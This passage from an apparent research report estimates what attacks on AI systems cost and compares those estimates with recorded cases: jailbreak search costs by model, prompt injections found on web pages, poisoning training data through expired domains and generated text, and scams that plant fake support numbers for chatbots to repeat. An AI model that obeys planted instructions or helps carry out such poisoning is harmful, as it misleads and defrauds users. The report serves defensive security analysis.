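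The attacker's skill makes an even larger difference. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it cost in July 2026 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of several models, then 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance.

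| Model | Found in 1,000 random tries | Cost of finding one at random | Found in 500 guided tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Only a lower bound | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Only a lower bound | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the attack success rate about 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each attempt cost the same as before, the cost of a jailbreak would fall to roughly $5 for Grok 4.5, which was already the cheaper of the two to break, and $11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the expert's time. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. This suggests that cost estimates are better for ranking systems than for predicting how much an attacker would spend.

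When the researchers found no jailbreak, they could calculate only the minimum an attacker would have to spend. That minimum applies to their collection of techniques, which excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, so someone with a better method could spend less.

A success rate also depends on the best known attack. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported success rates below 10% for fixed attack texts. According to Chen and colleagues, newer attacks that adapt to the defence succeed more than 95% of the time, although the model's training was the same. A cost per success estimated from the first figure would have been about ten times too high, even with exact prices.

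Another team can rerun AgentDojo with the same model, attack texts and number of attempts and expect a similar success rate, so the benchmark is useful for checking whether a change to a model helped. It is poorly suited to judging whether an attack is worth carrying out, because it contains no prices and starts with the attacker's text already in place.

Adding the cost of computation to a benchmark result isn't enough to measure what an attack costs. In *PIArena* (2026), an attack that revises its text after each failure needed an average of 1.0 to 1.9 rounds against six of seven defences, and 4.6 against the seventh. Each test case took about eight seconds. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reported jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 Turbo at an average of 88 cents each. When computation is this cheap, doubling or tripling its price hardly affects an attacker who also has to buy a domain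 or wait a month for an account to become usable.

### Rewards for finding AI flaws

Some companies publish what they will pay for a working attack. In October 2025, Google opened a reward programme for flaws in its AI products, with up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws, or up to $30,000 with bonuses. Qualifying attacks included planted instructions that make a product act against its user, for example by unlocking the user's door. That year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

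These sums are roughly 70 to 500 times the $58 and $278 in the table above, but the two sets of figures measure different things. A company sets its reward according to the harm it fears and the attention it wants from skilled testers. Someone who collects $20,000 may have spent an afternoon or several months on the attack. A claimed reward shows only that somebody was willing to find and report the flaw for that amount.

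An unclaimed reward could be a lower bound on the cost of an attack, as Schechter proposed, but only if enough capable people tried to claim it. OpenAI restricted its offer to approved applicants. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks that only produce unwanted text, so a lack of paid reports is no evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find.

Testers also usually attack their own accounts, using text they placed there themselves. The reward then covers the work of finding instructions that the product will obey, but not the work of getting them to a stranger's agent, which a criminal would also have to pay for.

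Another difficulty is that repairs to a model may be incomplete. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw completely, so the next tester has to find a new one. But a model trained to ignore one planted message may still follow the same request in different words. The next successful attack could then cost much less than the first, even if the company offers the same reward for it.

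## Why cheap attacks may go unused, and what software security has found

Many of the attacks priced so far cost less than $100. Research on the economics of cybercrime explains why attackers may ignore even attacks that cheap. Records of software flaws give a rough test of whether attackers mostly use the easiest attacks.

### Average gain and average cost

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year. They argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across everyone they attack, so an attack that works easily on one person can lose money across a million. Security specialists often assume that a person is only as safe as their weakest protection, but if that were so, criminals should have robbed far more people.

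Their example is a bank account that a thief can open by knowing the name of the customer's dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning a dog's name costs 50 cents, that the name opens one account in 100, and that the thief gets $1,000 out of one opened account in 50.

| | Number | Money |
|---|---|---|
| People researched | 1,000,000 | −$500,000 |
| Accounts opened | 10,000 | |
| Accounts that yield money | 200 | +$200,000 |
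| Result | | −$300,000 |

Each opened account costs only $50, so the attack would look cheap in a test that counted every opened account as a success. But each account that yields money costs $2,500 and brings in $1,000. A thief who knew in advance which 200 people to target could spend $100 and collect $200,000.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition for a profitable attack as

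average gain per attack − cost per attack > 0

The average gain covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. In the example, the average gain is 20 cents and the cost is 50 cents.

Turning access into money is often the hardest part of an attack. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. A mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites a market where criminals bought control of hacked computers for $100 to $180 per thousand. These prices are more than a decade old, and cryptocurrency has since made stolen money easier to move.

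### When profitable targets are rare

The thief with the dogs' names could try to research only promising targets. Herley shows that this gets harder as profitable targets become rarer. If d is the share of people worth attacking, and the attacker looks for some visible sign of them, then

odds that a chosen person is worth attacking = d / (1 − d) × (share of good targets with the sign / share of other people with it)

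Suppose one person in 100 is worth attacking and the sign picks out people who are good targets 90% of the time. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, the same sign is right less than 1% of the time. (Herley gives 0.09%, but he uses a shortcut that is inaccurate for chances as high as 90%. The full formula gives about 0.9%.)

The attacker can respond by looking for a stricter sign. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the sign has to be about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative, and a strict one also misses most of the good targets. The attacker then reaches a smaller share of a smaller group, so a tenfold drop in the density of good targets generally reduces the attacker's gains more than tenfold, according to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version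 of Herley's paper. Learning which signs to look for is also difficult because it requires data on many past victims.

Wealth is one of the more useful signs of a valuable target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that targeting victims individually is profitable only if a few people have very high value and the attacker can identify them. It estimates that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so an attacker who chooses victims by wealth would ignore nearly everyone.

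### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley applies the profit condition only to attackers who want money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) lists other motives, including curiosity, ideology, trade secrets and national security. In 1996, for example, hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice".

An attacker with a political or personal motive only needs to be able to afford the attack. They may also need fewer steps than a thief. If all they want is for a chatbot to repeat a false claim about a vaccine, they don't have to recruit a money mule or find a buyer. A low attack cost is therefore more informative about political or personal attacks than about theft.

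### Small targets and language models

Carlini and colleagues use a similar profit calculation to explain why criminals have mostly attacked popular software:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. An attacker who must spend even $1,000 to find a flaw needs several thousand victims to expect a profit. Programs with fewer users were therefore fairly safe even when badly written.

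Language models reduce the cost of finding software flaws. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of which were serious. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious one, not counting the time spent checking the reports. One extension took its settings from an expired domain, so anyone who bought the domain could have changed what the extension did to web pages.

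Carlini and colleagues concluded that the search was not yet profitable for criminals. Companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for a comparable flaw, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is worth much less. But the researchers expected the price of running a model to keep falling.

Models can also do work that used to require a person for each victim. In one test, which assumed that the attacker could already run code on a bank's web page, a model sent $500 through the site in 18 steps, at a cost of about $3. In the invented example of the dogs' names, a model that found each name for 5 cents would turn a loss of $300,000 into a profit of $150,000.

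### Does an easy attack get used?

The profit argument explains why some cheap attacks go unused, but it doesn't show whether a measure of attack cost can predict which attacks people will use. In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed work on measuring security from 1981 to 2008, the period in which Schechter proposed the cost to break. He complained that researchers rarely checked their measures against what happened to real systems, and concluded that the validity of most methods was still unclear.

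Software flaws are the nearest thing to a test, because many have a public identifier, a published score and, if attackers use them, a record of that. The most common score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Part of it is an exploitability score for how easy a flaw is to attack. Malaiya (2020), in *Security Vulnerabilities*, gives the formula from version 2:

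exploitability = 20 × access × complexity × authentication

Each factor has three possible values. Access ranges from 0.395 if the attacker needs local access to the computer to 1.0 if they can reach the flaw over a network. Complexity ranges from 0.35 for a difficult attack to 0.71 for a simple one. Authentication ranges from 0.45 if the attacker has to log in several times to 0.704 if no login is needed. The flaws that are easiest to exploit score 20 × 1.0 × 0.71 × 0.704, or about 10, and the hardest score about 1.2. The score is a crude measure of attack cost, based on access rights and difficulty instead of money.

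In a 2015 study of flaws in Windows 7, Younis and Malaiya found no significant correlation between this score and whether an exploit existed. The correlation was −0.146, so flaws rated easier to exploit were, if anything, slightly less likely to have an exploit. Microsoft's own exploitability rating predicted exploits no better, with a correlation of −0.078. The study covered one operating system and counted exploits rather than attacks, so it doesn't rule out a relationship in other software or with actual attacks.

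The ratings do seem to contain some information about difficulty. Malaiya reports that half of the flaws rated low in complexity came to light within 2 years of the first affected release, compared with 6.5 years for those rated medium. He also suggests why high scores may not lead to attacks. Companies that pay for reports of flaws tend to rate the same flaws highly, so they may buy reports of the most attractive ones and repair them before criminals can use them, in which case a warning that an attack is easy can make it less likely.

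### Predicting from observed attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS ratings, online discussion and published exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that a machine-learning model combines about 1,400 such signals and updates the estimates every day. The model learns from past attacks how to weigh the signals, whereas a committee of experts settled the CVSS formula by consensus.

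The two systems overlap only partly. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found a moderate correlation between EPSS and CVSS scores. Some correlation is expected because EPSS uses CVSS ratings as an input. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a comparison of four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, in which only five appeared in every system's top 100.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of choosing which flaws to repair. Empirical Security helps develop EPSS, so this is the developers' own test.

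| Rule | Flaws to repair | Exploited flaws covered | Repairs that address an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS, set to similar coverage | 6% | roughly the same | 47% |

A random half of all flaws would include about half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule does about 1.5 times as well as chance. EPSS does about 12 times as well as chance.

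The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder outside test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed the scores of 38,368 flaws published in 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication. They removed flaws already in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so neither system got credit for known attacks. They then selected 5% of the flaws using each system's scores and checked which ones entered the catalogue over the next 180 days.

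| Flaws published | Later listed as exploited | Picked by CVSS | Picked by EPSS | Picked by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Picking at random would have found about two of the 40. EPSS did much better, but both systems missed more than half. Even on the EPSS list, only about one flaw in 120 later entered the catalogue. Eleven cases are too few to show which system was better in early 2026.

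CVSS also gives many easy flaws the same score, which makes them hard to rank. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws selected by CVSS score came from a large group tied at 9.8, and the researchers had to choose among that group by publication date. A different choice could have included as few as three or as many as nine of the 40 exploited flaws.

EPSS estimates can change when new evidence appears. For one flaw published in December 2025, the estimated chance of exploitation was 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. The flaw entered the catalogue in March 2026. There would have been no reason to raise a score based only on how easy the flaw was to attack.

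Some of that evidence is open data, since anyone can publish exploit code or discuss a flaw online. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for prominent flaws, and that many supposed exploits contain no attack code. Empirical Security says it improved how version 5 sorts such code. Without that improvement, an attacker could perhaps have distracted defenders by publishing convincing fakes.

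### More flaws, about the same share exploited

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000. This was more than double the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and said that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a similar share to before.

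If the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws rises. At 1.4%, it would go from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. A defender who tracked only the percentage would miss this doubling in the number of flaws that need urgent repair.

These numbers are estimates from a percentage. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines four catalogues of exploited flaws, counted 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026, and 57,883 flaws were published in the same period. It warns against dividing the first number by the second. More organisations can now issue identifiers for flaws, which raises the number of recorded flaws even if attacks don't change. A new listing can also be for an old flaw, and attackers were still trying to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018 in September 2026.

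The share also depends heavily on what counts as exploitation:

| Who counted | What counts as exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Martinuz and Ceravolo | Entered the US catalogue within 210 days of publication | 0.3% |
| VulnCheck | Exploitation known to the company | about 1.4% |
| Empirical Security | Any sign of exploitation in one month, for flaws of any age | about 5% |

So far, cheaper discovery does not seem to have made each flaw more likely to be used. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that VulnCheck had found attackers exploiting about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered. A VulnCheck researcher said AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. Many of the flaws were new, so attackers had had little time to use them.

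Attackers can move quickly when a target is valuable. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for health records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies that VulnCheck put online after publishing a batch of flaws in the program on 8 November. The first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses.

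More than 100 new OpenEMR flaws came out that month, but the attackers used only six of them, along with two older ones. One reason may be that an attacker who already has a way in gains little from a second. Attackers could therefore exploit only a small share of a program's flaws and still attack every copy of it.

None of the eight flaws was in the US government's catalogue when Baines wrote on 4 December. A study that relied on that catalogue would have counted all of them as unused.

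### What applies to open data

The profit argument applies best to attacks that need work for each victim. An attacker who writes false help pages for one company's payment system has to learn how that company works, and may then find that its agent cannot send money. Herley contrasts such attacks with "scalable" ones, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked.

Planted comments and poisoned datasets are scalable. Suppose a $10 page earns $300 from one visit in 5,000, which is as rare as the paying accounts in the example of the dogs' names. Each visit brings in 6 cents on average and costs the attacker nothing extra, so the expected earnings cover the $10 after about 167 visits. The attacker doesn't need to know which visitors are worth attacking, but does need enough visitors and a way to turn a changed answer into money. A page that many people see is also more likely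 to attract a moderator or a rival.

The results from software are a good reason not to rank open-data attacks by cost alone. CVSS did somewhat better than chance, and EPSS usually did better than CVSS because it also uses evidence of what attackers are doing. A similar system for open data could track purchases of expired domains that datasets still link to, or bursts of comments on pages that agents often retrieve. Its developers would also need a record of which attempts succeeded to check its predictions.

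That record would be harder to collect than it is for software. A decoy server can detect an attempt to use a known flaw, but a planted product recommendation may look like any other comment, and a backdoor in a trained model may have no visible effect until someone uses its trigger. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open data than for software, and even software records miss some visible attacks.

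A software company can usually fix a flaw after a warning, but a forum that lets strangers post has no flaw to fix, so a published attack on AI systems that read it may stay cheap for years. During that time, the attack could become profitable if language models get cheaper or someone finds a new way to make money from agents.

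## Recorded attacks compared with estimated costs

Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had already tried to poison an image dataset by buying expired domains, but they looked for signs of an attack and found none. In 2023, they knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale dataset by any method. The domains cost tens of dollars, the lists of links are public, and the weakness existed for years before anyone described it. If a low cost were enough to attract attackers, someone should have carried out this attack by now.

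### A search for purchased domains

After an attack through an expired domain, the domain has a new owner and its images have changed since the dataset was released. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both signs. They took each domain's latest purchase date from public registration records, and compared images by cryptographic hash and by a perceptual measure that ignores harmless changes such as resizing.

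For CC-3M, the researchers had the original images and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Using the perceptual comparison, they found one domain with both traces. Its new owner was a domain squatter, someone who buys unused names, and the server returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded CC-3M after that purchase would have collected the advertisement with the captions of the missing images. The squatter had corrupted a few training examples, probably without knowing the dataset existed. The hash comparison flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let a record lapse and re-encoded their images.

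LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images, only numerical summaries made by CLIP. By August 2022, about 183 million images, nearly half the dataset, no longer closely matched their summaries. These images came from 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

A sample of that size could miss a small attack. If 2,500 of the domains were a random sample, finding no attack among them would show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 0.12% of all the domains, or some 5,000, were malicious. The check of the 700 is more informative because an attacker on a budget prefers domains with many images. But an attacker who needs images with particular captions may have to buy many small domains, and the CC-3M search left out any domain with ten images or fewer.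 A new owner could also send altered images only to programs that download datasets and show everyone else the original images.

The last copy of LAION-400M in the search is from August 2022, before the researchers published the price of the attack and before ChatGPT made AI a subject of public anger. The search is good evidence that criminals had not used the attack heavily by then, but it can't show whether anyone has bought domains for this purpose since.

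### Instructions hidden in ordinary web pages

Hidden instructions for AI systems are even cheaper, since anyone who runs a website can add them for free. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common these instructions are by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

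The researchers collected 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, inspected samples, and read the unclear cases one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000.

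| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A visitor, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The rarest attackers are strangers who write on other people's sites, the group whose costs Graf and colleagues estimated. If 3.4% of these pages had comments, as in Graf and colleagues' crawl, the search covered about 40 million pages with comments. Visitors had left a recognisable injection on 127 pages in all. Free posting has evidently not led to many attacks of this kind, or not many that were still online when the crawler visited.

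To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. One injection can have several purposes, so the counts below add up to more than the total of 15,387.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce useless output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
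| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

Promotion, at about 10% of injections, is the only common aim with an obvious profit. Almost no injections are meant to steal information. Most injection writers seem to want to annoy crawlers, keep them away or catch them out.

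Such people need to spend very little. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information a server sends with each page, so a single server setting can cover a whole site. Injection writers also copied one another, and 54 patterns accounted for 95% of all injections.

The injections rarely worked. The researchers gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, each in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. By comparison, the help pages that Xu and colleagues built for coding agents worked in 61% to 86% of scenarios. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that most people who plant instructions on the web put much less effort into them than researchers do. The success rate of a carefully built attack therefore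 shouldn't be combined with the number of crude ones on the web.

The count is a lower bound because the search could find only known phrases in plain text, nearly all of them English. It could not find text that a site shows only to AI agents. It would also miss a false product recommendation that contains no instruction, the kind of text that influenced research agents in the Cornell study. The number may be growing, since Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections in Common Crawl rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

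### How long they last, and why popular sites have fewer

Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the 9,676 pages. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an injection three months before the crawl, 77% six months before, and 66% a year before.

These figures overstate how long injections last. An injection that stays up for a year is twelve times as likely to be there on the day of a crawl as one that stays up for a month, so a single crawl finds mostly the long-lived ones. In January 2026, three months after the crawl, the researchers opened pages with injections in ordinary page elements and found that about a third of those injections had gone. Some had been in job listings that had since closed.

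Injections were less common on popular sites. The rates were low among the 10,000 highest-ranked domains, rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, and were highest between ranks 100,000 and one million. Differences in attack cost could explain this pattern. A popular site can afford moderators and security staff, so placing text there should take more work, and the researchers suggest that tighter controls explain the low rates on banking and air travel sites.

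But the cost of access can't explain most of the pattern, because site operators wrote four fifths of the injections and needed nobody's permission. A large retailer could add a header about as cheaply as a blogger, but the retailer probably wants AI systems to read and recommend its pages, while the blogger may get nothing from crawlers except extra traffic to pay for.

A fair test of cost would use only the injections that visitors posted. There were 220 of these on 81 hosts, too few to compare sites by both popularity and subject. Popular sites may also delete such text sooner, so a crawl might find less of it even if visitors posted it just as often.

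Sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services broke the pattern, with raised injection rates even at high or middling ranks. On many job and shopping sites, outsiders can publish a listing and make money if an AI system favours it, so it is unclear from these sites whether easy access or the potential profit attracts the injections.

### Fake support numbers

Criminals seeking money have used a simpler method. They publish a false phone number and wait for an AI system to repeat it. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind. Scammers had planted fake airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites, among other places, and AI systems presented the numbers as official. Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the affected systems.

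The British operator Virgin Media O2 later warned customers that criminals were exploiting AI tools to show them false contact details, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 UK Warn AI Tools Directing Customers to Fake Support* (2026). In September 2026, the news site NEWSru.co.il reported that Israeli researchers had identified a campaign called Dark Sourcery, in which attackers got false phone numbers, email addresses and links into answers from AI systems including ChatGPT and Gemini.

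These campaigns fit the cost estimates for web search reasonably well. Guerra and colleagues' pages cost about $19 each and did best on an established domain. A scammer who hacks a university site gets an established domain without waiting years. Hacking the site also has a cost, but none of these reports gives a figure.

The attacker's gain is easier to see. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a property developer in Las Vegas who asked Google's AI for the number of a cruise line's shuttle service. The man who answered knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices, so the developer gave him a credit card number. The next morning the card had fraudulent charges. The money from one such call could cover the cost of publishing many web pages with false numbers.

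The scam also avoids the problem Herley described of finding the few people worth attacking. The scammer spends no effort on a victim until the victim calls, and everyone who calls already wants to buy something or sort out a booking. The call centre then makes money from the false answer, which most attacks on AI systems have no way to do.

Even so, low cost may not have drawn these criminals to AI. Gizmodo notes that scammers have put fake support numbers into Google's search results for years. If an AI assistant reads the same pages, the scammers reach its users at no extra cost, and might not know it. Aurascape describes the campaign as a deliberate attack on AI systems, but it also sells protection for them, and a false number on a hacked page could be meant for both people and AI systems.

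Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the company Podqi asked three chatbots shopping questions about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites that impersonated a retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper. The owner of a fake shop can take money from anyone who finds it, with or without a chatbot, so these rates measure exposure and not the number of attacks on chatbots.

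### Forums, sellers and propaganda

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell estimated what a short comment could do to a research agent before they had evidence that anyone was posting such comments. After an early version of their paper became public, several online communities reported that they were already targets. Zhang and colleagues write that moderators had seen content meant to manipulate AI answers and had changed their rules in response. The paper cites a June 2026 article by the news site 404 Media about companies that use Reddit to manipulate AI answers.

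In this case, real behaviour does match a cheap attack from a study. The match is weaker than it looks because the reports came after the publicity, which may have encouraged new attempts or helped moderators recognise something that had gone on for a while. There is no count of the posts, how many stayed up, or how many answers changed.

Marketing is also hard to distinguish from an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite marketers who say that optimising text for AI systems raises their clients' profits, though the evidence is anecdotal. A seller who pays for honest forum reviews and one who invents customers are both trying to influence the same AI answers, and the resulting posts may look alike.

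Over more than a decade, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia, and nobody exposed them until 2022. As far as anyone knows, the editor was not attacking AI systems. But a developer who used Wikipedia snapshots from those years would have collected the fake articles, even if the editor couldn't predict when the snapshot software would copy a page. An estimate based on quickly reverted vandalism doesn't include the years the editor spent writing.

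The evidence on state propaganda has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 *Wired* article, which reported that chatbots repeated sanctioned Russian propaganda, as a sign that manipulation already happens outside research. State media publish for human readers anyway, so a chatbot that repeats their material shows only that it was exposed to it. To show an attack, we would need evidence that somebody wrote or spread the material with chatbots in mind, such as a large network of sites that hardly any people visit.

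### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly try to damage AI training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026 and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or said they had taken. Data poisoning made up 151 of them (4.6%). Altering one's own pictures so that models learn less from them was more common. Nightshade, a tool that does this, was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release, but the number of altered pictures that people then put online is unknown.

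The best-documented poisoning project is Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Website owners can set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it. When the researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand, 68% contained at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic. The developer released 11 new versions between February and June 2026 and wrote more than half of the posts in the project's forum. In the general cost formula, the developer's work accounts for nearly all of F, the cost of preparation, since other participants only have to change a server setting.

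Public filters are a poor defence against some of this material. Poison Fountain's code passed the filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code. Someone would still have to upload the code to a public repository, because those filters work on repository files, not web pages. The service's text passed three sets of filters 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the time.

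Getting crawled at all was less certain. The researchers found eight public sites that people had described as serving generated material. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored pages of this kind from three of them:

| Site | Distinct documents stored |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes, a maze of generated pages that traps crawlers | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made maze | 55 |
| The Poison Fountain service | 14 |

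All three sites belonged to the people who built the tools. The others failed for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another, an independent copy of Poison Fountain, had no record in Common Crawl. Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. In a separate test, however, FineWeb's filters rejected every Iocaine page.

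The researchers searched two crawls in FineWeb, a finished training corpus, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from the maze in those two crawls. The other two sites in the table could not have been in FineWeb, which then covered crawls only up to June 2025.

The useful figure for estimating cost is that one of 36 maze pages was included, rather than that it was one document in 443 million. The researchers had run archived maze pages through a copy of FineWeb's filters and found that 3.0% passed, which predicts about 1.1 pages out of 36. Estimated inclusion probabilities can rarely be checked against a real corpus. Here the estimate matched the result, but a count of one is weak evidence, since zero or three would not have been surprising either.

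If 3% of crawled pages enter FineWeb, it would take about 8,300 crawled pages to get 250 into the dataset, the number used in the simple backdoor experiment. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495 crawled pages in six months, so at that rate it would take more than eight years to supply enough. The comparison also overstates the maze's potential as a backdoor attack, because its text contains no trigger. The developer built the maze to waste crawlers' time, and no one in the study trained a model to test whether its output does any harm.

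People who run these tools expect no profit, so a low cost should matter more to them than to a thief. Yet most people in these communities chose to alter their own pictures or just talk. Anyone angry about image generators could also have bought expired domains that appear in the generators' training datasets. The LAION-400M search ended in August 2022, three months before the Reddit posts begin, so it could not have detected such purchases by people in these communities.

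### Costs and records by route

The table below compares the estimates from earlier in the report with the recorded cases. The gains are judgements, because almost no source measures what an attacker earned.

| Route | Estimated cost | Likely gain | Recorded attacks | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image datasets | $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M | Low: no clear way to make money, and the victim is unknown | None found; one squatter's advertisements | Fair for large domains up to 2022, poor since |
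| Edits timed for Wikipedia snapshots | About 15 free edits for each one that gets in | Mostly political or personal | None known to Carlini and colleagues in 2023 | Poor: a timed edit looks like ordinary vandalism |
| Text in pretraining data | About 6,300 comments for 250 documents, or one setting on the attacker's own site | Low in money; satisfaction for protesters | 564 generated documents in Common Crawl, one page in FineWeb | Good on placement, none on harm to a model |
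| Votes, labels and uploaded datasets | An account or a job, plus a few hundred examples | Unclear | None in the studies of this route, which are experiments | Poor |
| Answers that use web search | A free comment, or about $19 a page | High if the victim calls or buys | Fake support numbers, including Dark Sourcery; forums that reported manipulation | Fair that it happens, poor on how often |
| Instructions hidden in web pages | Close to nothing on one's own site | High only if an agent can pay or send data | 9,676 pages, mostly by site operators; one payment scam | Good as a minimum count of explicit text |
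| Software packages and invented domains | Nothing, or about $10 for a domain | High: logins, or control of computers | The ctx takeover in 2022; phishing on domains that models had also invented | Good for ctx, weak on any link to AI |

The estimated cost of a basic attempt is less than $100 for nearly every route, and the larger requirements, such as aged accounts or a good search position, mostly have no price. Because the estimates are so similar, they can't explain why criminals use one route and ignore another.

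The gains differ much more. Scammers and phishers appear where a false answer or a stolen login brings in money within days. The routes into training data have attracted protesters, who don't need to be paid, and people like the squatter, who weren't thinking about AI. This is what we would expect if the profit argument were right. But seven rough categories are a weak test, and another explanation fits them just as well.

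### Why the records can't settle the question

The attacks that make money quickly are also the ones that victims notice. A traveller sees strange charges on a credit card, while a developer whose model mislabels one picture may never find out. As an invented example, suppose that people notice half of all support scams but only one dataset poisoning in a thousand. Five recorded scams would then suggest about ten real ones, but zero recorded poisonings would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with nearly 3,000 actual poisonings. The true detection rates are unknown for every route in the table.

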